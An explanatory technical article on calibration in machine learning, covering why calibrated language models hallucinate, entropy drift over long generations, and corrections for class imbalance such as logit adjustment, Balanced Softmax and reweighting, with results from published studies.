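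For a birthday that the training text never mentions, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error, which is wrong for the valid half of the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both about 0.997.

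A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If the training text answers such questions with dates, the model puts all its probability on an answer that never appears there, so δ is 1 and the bound is below zero. However, the model's cross-entropy is infinite, while guessing uniformly among 365 dates gives a cross-entropy of log 365, or about 5.9. Training on cross-entropy therefore favours guessing.

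How often this happens depends on how many facts are effectively unlearnable. Kalai and colleagues estimate that number from the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, using an approach that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. When 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact lower bound is the singleton rate minus δ, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of facts. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8 per cent for a million facts and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

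### Before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Its histograms, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show how often the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were right at each level of probability. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, interpret this as a consequence of reducing hallucinations. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers would also make calibration worse.

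The histograms support the theory only indirectly, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. The histograms concern the probabilities of the options A, B, C and D, while δ concerns the probabilities of whole texts.

Newer tests of post-trained models mostly measure behaviour, such as the confidence a model states or whether it answers. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked models that handle both images and text how confident they were in their answers. Most were overconfident across a wide range of stated confidence, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was well calibrated on every task, so post-training doesn't always ruin calibration.

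Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told each model how its answers would be scored. Under the two strictest scoring rules, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 or 90 per cent likely to be right. Under both rules, all four models scored lower than they would have by declining every question. If a model estimated its chances accurately and answered only when they exceeded the threshold, its answers would earn points on average.

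### Objections to the argument about hallucination

Some objections concern the assumptions about facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the size of the training corpus. Past a certain size, the bound no longer guarantees any errors, so it does not rule out that collecting enough text would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence on corpus size by assuming that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the average unseen statement. *Innovation* then proves a stronger result about when hallucination must occur.

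The correction in the later theorem of Kalai and colleagues shrinks as the data grows, but the theorem makes its own strong assumption that each correct answer is chosen uniformly at random, independently of the others. Real facts are often partly predictable; for example, someone's graduation year narrows down their year of birth. The singleton rate can therefore overstate the rate of unavoidable errors.

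Calibration doesn't explain why language models invent references to books and articles, one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references appear many times in the training text and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate, which is consistent with these errors, and that a network can also fail because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

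Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable, though others have taken results like these to show that it is. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. By the theorem, such a system can't be calibrated to the training text, but a finished chatbot doesn't have to be. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues add that language models can decline to answer when uncertain.

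Training may also fail to make δ small. No parameter of a real network rescales exactly those texts whose probability exceeds a threshold, and a model that matches the data well on the next token may not match it on whole texts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These are naturally calibrated for single tokens but mostly write gibberish. Kalai and colleagues assume that large networks are flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, and note that one can estimate δ by comparing training texts with texts the model generates.

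### Drift over long generations

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) make such a comparison for the entropy of whole texts in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on human text. Entropy here is the average negative log probability that the model gives to its own output. A model with too much entropy writes incoherently, and one with too little repeats itself.

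The definition is again a stationarity condition. If we treat each whole text as a class whose logit is its log-probability, the best temperature is the one at which the entropy of the model's own text equals its loss on human text. Dividing each token's logits by a temperature is a different operation, and scaling whole texts exactly would require a sum over all possible texts.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. At each position, they compared the loss on 5,000 human texts with the entropy of 5,000 generated texts of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of generated text kept rising.

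In training, the model always continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own output. Suppose that at each step it has a one in a thousand chance of producing a token that throws it off course. On human text, this adds only about 0.001 per token to the loss, which is hardly noticeable. After 1,000 generated tokens, the chance that it has happened at least once is 63 per cent.

Cao and colleagues attribute these missteps to tokens that the model saw only once in training, which the singleton rate also counts. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training examples m as m^(1/α − 1). Ordinary text has an α close to 1, so the chance hardly falls. For the programming solutions, α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The measured exponents, with model size standing in for m, were about −0.05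 for text and −0.3 for code. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

Three datasets are too few to confirm the link between word frequencies and drift, as Cao and colleagues say. The finding that larger models drift almost as fast as smaller ones on ordinary text is better supported, because it held across the four families.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use a known theorem to argue that a model close to the true distribution at every token can still have the wrong entropy over a long text. The theorem's upper bound on the mismatch grows so quickly with length that it soon rules nothing out. The evidence that the mismatch is large comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

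The usual remedies, such as lowering the temperature or excluding improbable tokens, make generated text more coherent but raise the loss on human text, because the model then gives too little probability to things people write. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in instruction-tuned models, the largest of which had too little entropy.

They also prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high-entropy text, but it is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. Ahmed and Singh's decoding method makes a similar adjustment but evaluates only the few tokens that could still be chosen. It scored higher than the usual truncation methods on stories and summaries, as rated by language models, and on mathematical problems.

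## Imbalanced classes and how to correct for the learned frequencies

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still never predict a rare class. For example, the flexible model for the two blurry pictures, a and b, gives "shirt" the highest probability for both, so it gets all 30 coats and bags wrong.

### The log frequency in every logit

Bayes' rule shows why. Let f(x|k) be the share of class k's examples that have input x, and f(x) the share of all examples that have it. Then

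q(k|x) = π_k f(x|k) / f(x)

A model that matches the conditional frequencies has logits equal to log q(k|x) plus a shared constant. Since f(x) is the same for every class, it can go into that constant:

z_k = log π_k + log f(x|k) + constant

Only the second term depends on the input. Picture b accounts for 25 of the 70 shirts, 16 of the 20 coats and 9 of the 10 bags, so f(b|k) is 0.36 for shirts, 0.80 for coats and 0.90 for bags. The picture is 2.5 times as typical of bags as of shirts, but shirts are seven times as common, so "shirt" is still 2.8 times as probable as "bag". A picture would have to be more than seven times as typical of bags as of shirts for "bag" to be more probable than "shirt". If one class is 100 times as common as another, that threshold rises to 100, and the log frequencies alone put the two logits 4.6 apart.

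On ImageNet-LT, Zhu and colleagues measured the recall of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, meaning the share of each class's images that it classified correctly. On a test set with 50 images per class, recall averaged 66 per cent for head classes, 38 per cent for medium classes and 9 per cent for tail classes. The log frequencies explain only part of this gap. The network also learns tail classes slowly, and a handful of images represents a class poorly. Recall on tail classes was only about half as high on test images as on training images.

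### Data with the same frequencies

If the class frequencies in use are the same as in training, and all mistakes are equally bad, the learned frequencies need no correction. Choosing the most probable class then gives the fewest mistakes. In the example, this rule gets 70 photos out of 100 right, while answering "bag" for picture b would get only 54 right.

When some mistakes are worse than others, we can keep the probabilities and change the decision rule to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose failing to recognise a bag has a penalty of 5 and any other mistake has a penalty of 1. For picture b, the expected penalty is 0.32 × 1 + 0.18 × 5 = 1.22 for "shirt", 1.40 for "coat" and 0.82 for "bag", so "bag" is the best answer although its probability is only 0.18. With two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold on the probability of the positive class. If the penalty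 for missing a positive example is c times the penalty for a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c), or 0.1 for c = 9.

The balanced error, a common measure for imbalanced data, corresponds to one such choice of costs. It averages the error rates of the classes, so a class with ten examples counts as much as one with a thousand. A model that always answers "shirt" has an ordinary error of 30 per cent and a balanced error of 67 per cent. Because a mistake on class k has an effective cost of 1/π_k, the balanced error is lowest when we pick the class with the largest p_k/π_k.

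### Data with different frequencies

Training data often have different class frequencies from the data the model will be used on. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on the study's data learns a disease frequency of one half, which is far from the frequency in a clinic.

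The correction assumes that inputs within each class look the same in both settings, so that f(x|k) does not change. Let π′_k be the new frequency of class k and f′(x) the new share of input x. Bayes' rule in the training data gives f(x|k) = q(k|x) f(x) / π_k. Putting this into Bayes' rule for the new data gives

q′(k|x) = (π′_k / π_k) × q(k|x) × f(x) / f′(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can multiply each predicted probability by π′_k/π_k and rescale the results to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding log(π′_k/π_k) to each logit, which changes only the biases.

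If the three kinds of clothing become equally common, the correction for picture b is:

| | Shirt | Coat | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Frequency in training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Output divided by frequency | 0.71 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The correction changes the most probable class for one picture from "shirt" to "bag". The probabilities for picture a change from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.68, 0.21, 0.11), so "shirt" remains its most probable class. On data with equal class frequencies, the correction raises average recall from 33 to 51 per cent. On the original mix of photos, the same change would lower accuracy from 70 to 54 per cent.

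The effect can be large. If the medical model gives someone a 0.9 chance of having the disease, and 1 per cent of the clinic's patients have it, the corrected probability is 0.08.

The new frequencies are often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the unlabelled new data. Starting from the training frequencies, they correct every prediction with the current estimate, average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat. Suppose a two-class model trained on equal frequencies gives every input a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of being positive, and 26 per cent of the new inputs get 0.9. The estimated share of positives goes from 0.50 to 0.31, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21, and converges to 0.20. This is correct if the model's probabilities were right in training, because 90 per cent of positives and 10 per cent of negatives then get 0.9, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

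They tested the procedure by training a small neural network on simulated data with 20 features, using 500 examples of each of two classes. The network then classified test sets in which the first class made up between 10 and 90 per cent of the examples. When it made up 10 per cent, the procedure estimated 14.7 per cent, and accuracy rose from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. Correcting with the true frequencies would have given 94.0 per cent. When the classes were equally common, as in training, accuracy hardly changed. When the first class made up close to 10 or 90 per cent, the estimates were too close to the training frequencies, probably because the network's probabilities were imperfect.

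The assumption that inputs within a class are distributed the same way in training and in use can fail. People recruited for a study may have more advanced disease than those who come to a clinic. The ill people in the two groups then look different, and reweighting the classes doesn't fix the predictions. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises a related problem for tail classes. Their few training images cover little of each class's variety, so new images can differ greatly from those the model was trained on.

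### Logit adjustment

For recognition tasks with many classes, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, turned the correction into two procedures aimed at the balanced error. One trains a network with ordinary cross-entropy and then picks the class with the largest value of

z_k − τ log π_k

The coefficient τ sets the strength of this correction. With τ = 1, it is the prior correction for equal class frequencies, which statisticians had used for decades with two classes.

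The other procedure puts the frequencies into the training loss:

loss = −log [ π_c^τ exp(z_c) / (π_1^τ exp(z_1) + … + π_K^τ exp(z_K)) ]

This is cross-entropy with τ log π_k added to each logit z_k. At prediction time we use z_k alone. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, arrived at the same loss with τ = 1 and called it Balanced Softmax.

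If p̃ denotes the probabilities that include the added term, the gradient of the loss with respect to z_k is p̃_k − y_k, so training still drives p̃ toward the class frequencies. In the constant model, p̃ settles at π and all the z_k are equal, because the added term already contains the log frequencies. For picture b, a flexible model ends with p̃ = (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), and applying softmax to the logits without the added term gives the corrected probabilities (0.17, 0.39, 0.44).

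The two procedures reach the same answers in a convex model with free biases, but they can lead to different solutions in a deep network because the added term changes the path of training. Applying both corrects for the learned frequencies twice. For picture b, this would give about (0.04, 0.30, 0.67), which is wrong for any data with equal class frequencies.

Menon and colleagues prove that the loss with τ = 1 is consistent for the balanced error, meaning that a flexible model that minimises it on unlimited data also has the lowest balanced error. They tested this on simulated data from two bell-shaped clouds of points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5 per cent of the examples in the first. The adjusted loss came close to the best possible balanced error, while other losses with margins based on class size did not. If each cloud has a variance of 1, the best ordinary logistic model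 misclassifies about 35 per cent of the rare class and 0.7 per cent of the common one. The corrected model misclassifies 7.9 per cent of each, which cuts the balanced error from 18 to 8 per cent. It also makes about three times as many mistakes in total, because nearly all the examples belong to the common class.

An older method divides each class's weight vector by its length, since common classes often have longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern when training with momentum, but with the Adam optimiser it disappeared or even reversed. Division also can't raise a rare class's negative logit above another class's positive one, because it doesn't change the sign of either.

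Logit adjustment lowered the balanced error on all the long-tailed image datasets. The figures are percentages averaged over five trials. Both CIFAR datasets have an imbalance ratio of 100, and iNaturalist contains photos of 8,142 species.

| Method (Menon and colleagues) | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
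| Adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjusted after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Most of the error remains despite the improvement. On CIFAR-100-LT, even the best version misclassifies more than half of the test images.

### Class weights and resampling

The oldest remedies multiply the loss on each example of class k by a weight w_k, or show the model rare classes more often. For a flexible model, the average weighted loss on the examples with input x is

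−(w_1 q(1|x) log p_1 + … + w_K q(K|x) log p_K)

This is a cross-entropy whose target is w_k q(k|x) instead of q(k|x). It is lowest when

p_k = w_k q(k|x) / (w_1 q(1|x) + … + w_K q(K|x))

With w_k = 1/π_k, this is the prior correction for equal frequencies. The outputs for picture b are again (0.17, 0.39, 0.44). Resampling the data so that every class appears equally often gives the same minimum, because showing an example twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its loss. A constant model trained either way learns to output 1/K for every class.

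Milder weights correct only partly for the class frequencies. With weights proportional to one over the square root of the frequency, picture b ends at (0.32, 0.38, 0.30), and its top class is "coat". Menon and colleagues describe a family of losses that combine weights with shifts of the logits and are all consistent for the balanced error. The family includes inverse-frequency weighting and the logit-adjusted loss.

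Inverse-frequency weighting and class-balanced sampling have the same minimum, but they aren't equally easy to train with. Places-LT, a set of scene photos, has 4,980 images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest. With inverse-frequency weights, an image from the smallest class counts 996 times as much in the loss as one from the largest, and Ren and colleagues warn that the resulting large gradients can make training unstable. Class-balanced sampling shows each of those 5 images 996 times as often as an image from the largest class, which makes the network more likely to memorise them.

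### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

The equivalence also assumes that some identical inputs have different labels, or that the model is too limited to separate the classes. When every input occurs once, each q(k|x) is 1 or 0, so multiplying by w_k and rescaling leaves it unchanged. Any model that drives the ordinary loss to zero also drives the weighted loss to zero.

A model trained on two examples, one from the rare class at x = 1 and one from the common class at x = −1, illustrates the effect the weights still have. The logit for the rare class is wx + b, and the rare example's loss has a weight of 100. Both parameters start at zero, and training takes very small steps. The table gives the decision boundary, the point where the two classes are equally probable. Without the weight, the boundary would be at 0 throughout training.

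| Steps × learning rate | Decision boundary with a weight of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.74 |
| 10 | −0.45 |
| 1,000 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary far toward the common example, which gives the rare class more room. The boundary then drifts back toward the middle. The weight makes the rare example's margin larger by a constant log 100, or about 4.6, which matters less and less as both margins grow with the logarithm of training time.

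Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photos, with 5,000 of each, and tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had vanished for most ratios. On an average test image, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78 per cent of the models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which raise agreement, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the weights mattered more than the random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT,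 a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

Batch normalisation and a penalty on squared weights each restored some of the effect. The penalty works because it stops the logits from growing, which gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the logits and didn't restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to class frequencies. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using the tendency of gradient descent to move toward large margins.

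Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that, for linear two-class models on separable data, class weights and shifts added to the logits in the loss (logit adjustment) both stop affecting the direction of the solution. A factor that multiplies the logits still affects it. If the loss halves the rare class's margin before scoring it, training has to make that margin twice as large as the other. In the two-point example, the boundary then settles at −1/3 instead of returning to 0.

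This factor slows learning of the rare class at the beginning of training, because halving that class's margin when all logits are near zero acts like halving its loss weight. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the factor with an added shift, which offsets this early slowdown. In their simulations with 100 examples, a tenth of them from the rare class, the factor gave a lower balanced error than a shift alone once the model had enough features to fit every example.

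The benchmark networks lie between the two extremes. They are trained with weight decay, and many do not fit all their data. Zhu and colleagues' networks for Places-LT, for example, had an average recall of only about 84 per cent on the training images. A shift can therefore still help, and in practice Balanced Softmax has done much better than weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy that Ren and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100-LT at three levels of imbalance.

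| Training (Ren and colleagues) | Imbalance 10 | Imbalance 100 | Imbalance 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 61.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Class-balanced weights | 61.4 | 42.3 | 36.7 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 61.2 | 42.6 | 37.8 |
| Balanced Softmax | 63.1 | 50.3 | 45.9 |

Weights and resampling did worse than no correction, by a margin that grew with the imbalance. On CIFAR-10-LT, where every class has at least 25 images, they did slightly better than no correction in most settings but fell well short of Balanced Softmax. The theory of the minimum doesn't predict this gap. Plausible reasons are that large weights make training unstable and that resampling leads the network to memorise repeated images, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

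Using Balanced Softmax with balanced sampling corrects for class frequencies twice, as does adjusting the logits both during and after training. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this combination on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. Resampling alone gave 45.8 per cent accuracy, logit adjustment alone 47.2, and both together 45.0. The combination had the best accuracy on tail classes, 31.4 per cent, but accuracy on head classes fell from over 62 per cent to 48.7.

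### The coefficient that works best

In theory the coefficient τ should be 1, but that assumes unlimited data and a model that reaches the minimum. Menon and colleagues found that other values could do better after training, which they attribute to calibration. Dividing all logits by a temperature T and then subtracting log π_k ranks the classes in the same order as subtracting T log π_k from the original logits, so a network that needs a temperature of 2 needs τ = 2. This fits the example with two points, where the logits keep growing and any fixed shift becomes too small.

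Zhu and colleagues studied the coefficient in the training loss, which they call β. For Places-LT they tried six values:

| β | Head recall | Medium recall | Tail recall | Average over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| 1.2 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| 1.3 | 34.9 | 29.9 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| 1.4 | 33.1 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| 1.5 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 27.8 | 30.0 |
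| 1.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

The best coefficient was 1.3, but 1.2 was almost as good. Larger coefficients keep moving recall from head classes to tail classes, and the average changes little because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

Over five runs each, the chosen coefficients beat β = 1 on all the long-tailed datasets. Most of the gains were below one percentage point, with rises from 51.1 to 51.6 on ImageNet-LT, from 29.4 to 30.1 on Places-LT and from 69.4 to 70.2 on iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 10, the difference was 0.03 points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance of 100, from 79.0 to 81.4, where recall rose from 71 to 82 per cent on tail classes and fell from 92 to 87 on head classes. Zhu and colleagues appear to have picked the coefficients by their recall on the test images, which favours those coefficients in the comparison. The results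 are good evidence that 1 is not always best, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and no formula gives the right value in advance.

The larger coefficients have been linked to the average predictions of trained networks, which are lower than the class frequencies for tail classes. A network that on average assigns rare classes less probability than their frequencies needs a larger correction than the standard one.

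### Estimating the frequencies a network has learned

Prior2Posterior, a method from Bhat and colleagues, averages a trained network's predictions over the training data and divides each prediction by this average instead of by the training frequency π_k. If the network were at a stationary point with free biases, the average would equal π_k and the two corrections would be identical. Any gain over dividing by π_k therefore comes from a mismatch between the network's average predictions and the training frequencies.

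On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 200, accuracy was 43.4 per cent without a correction, 48.7 with a correction based on the class frequencies and 49.6 with one based on the network's own averages. With an imbalance of 10, the two corrections gave 65.9 and 66.0. Most of the benefit comes from correcting at all, and the better estimate, from the network's averages, adds at most about a point. Both corrections include a coefficient tuned on held-out data.

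The method can also remove the influence of the training frequencies that remains after training with an adjusted loss, where dividing by π_k again would correct twice. It raised the accuracy of twelve published models for ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Bhat and colleagues prove that the corrected probabilities average to the new class frequencies, but their proof leaves out the final step of rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling doesn't change which class has the highest probability, but it changes the averages, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the rescaled probabilities.

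They also varied the class frequencies in the ImageNet-LT test set. When the test frequencies followed the training frequencies with an imbalance of 50, Balanced Softmax scored 62.5 per cent, and when the order of the classes was reversed, it scored 39.7. Balanced Softmax always corrects toward equal frequencies, whatever the test frequencies are. Their correction, which includes a term for the test frequencies, scored 67.6 and 51.1.

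### What rebalancing does to risk estimates

Rebalancing distorts a model's predicted probabilities when the model is used on data with the original class frequencies. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a complication, and a model trains on data resampled to contain equal numbers with and without it. The resampling multiplies every patient's odds by 99, so a model that minimises the training loss gives a patient with a true risk of 5 per cent a predicted risk of 84 per cent.

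With two classes, rebalancing multiplies every patient's odds by the same number at the minimum of the loss, so it doesn't change the order of the patients or any measure that depends only on that order. It has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on the rebalanced model selects exactly the patients whose original probability is above 0.01.

Studies of clinical prediction have also found that correcting for class imbalance can harm calibration. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions to simulated data and to data on ovarian tumours. They compared no correction with undersampling the common class, oversampling the rare one, and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. All three corrections produced models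 that strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome, and none ranked patients better than the uncorrected model. The corrections balanced the errors on the two classes, but changing the uncorrected model's decision threshold had much the same effect. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to other algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were at least as well calibrated as the corrected ones, and recalibrating the corrected models did not always fix their calibration.

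If we know the class shares used in resampling, we can remove the resulting shift in the classifier's outputs by applying the prior correction in reverse. This can't recover the data that undersampling discards, or make the model forget the few examples it memorised because oversampling repeated them many times.

### When rebalancing helps

Rebalancing does more than move a threshold when the model is too simple to match the conditional frequencies, because the weights then affect where the model makes its errors. Byrd and Lipton give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, where weighting some of the points changes the line. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a practical case of this kind, in which developers keep a trained network's earlier layers and retrain only the last one, which has fewer parameters than there are training examples. The data then aren't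 guaranteed to be separable, and the weights still affect the trained classifier.

Balanced sampling also works well when it is used only to retrain the last layer. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 100, a network trained on the original data reached 50.0 per cent accuracy after its last layer was retrained on balanced samples, while a network trained with balanced sampling from the start reached 42.6 per cent. The earlier layers benefit from the full variety of the head classes, and only the last layer, which holds the log frequencies, needs the rebalanced data.

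Weights also help when training stops early, because they make the network learn rare classes faster. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had improved on all four about equally by step 70.

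They explain this with a simplified model that uses squared error and lets training choose each example's features freely. As in the linear networks that Rubruck and colleagues analysed, the time needed to learn each pattern in the data is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. The pattern that separates the common classes is √R times stronger than the one that separates the rare classes, where R is the imbalance. Class weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency cancel this factor, so the model learns both patterns at the same time. The final solution is the same with or without these weights, so they help only if training stops before reaching it.

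Extreme imbalance is another reason to show rare classes more often. In LVIS, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects, the largest class has about 26,000 times as many examples as the smallest. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with Balanced Softmax alone had difficulty learning from classes that appear so seldom. They added a procedure that learns how much weight to give each class, based on the loss on a balanced subset of the training data. On rare classes, average precision, a score for how well a model finds and outlines objects, was 13.6 with ordinary softmax, 16.2 with Balanced Softmax, and 19.6 with Balanced Softmax and the learned weights. On frequent classes, adding the learned weights lowered average precision from 28.8 to 27.5.
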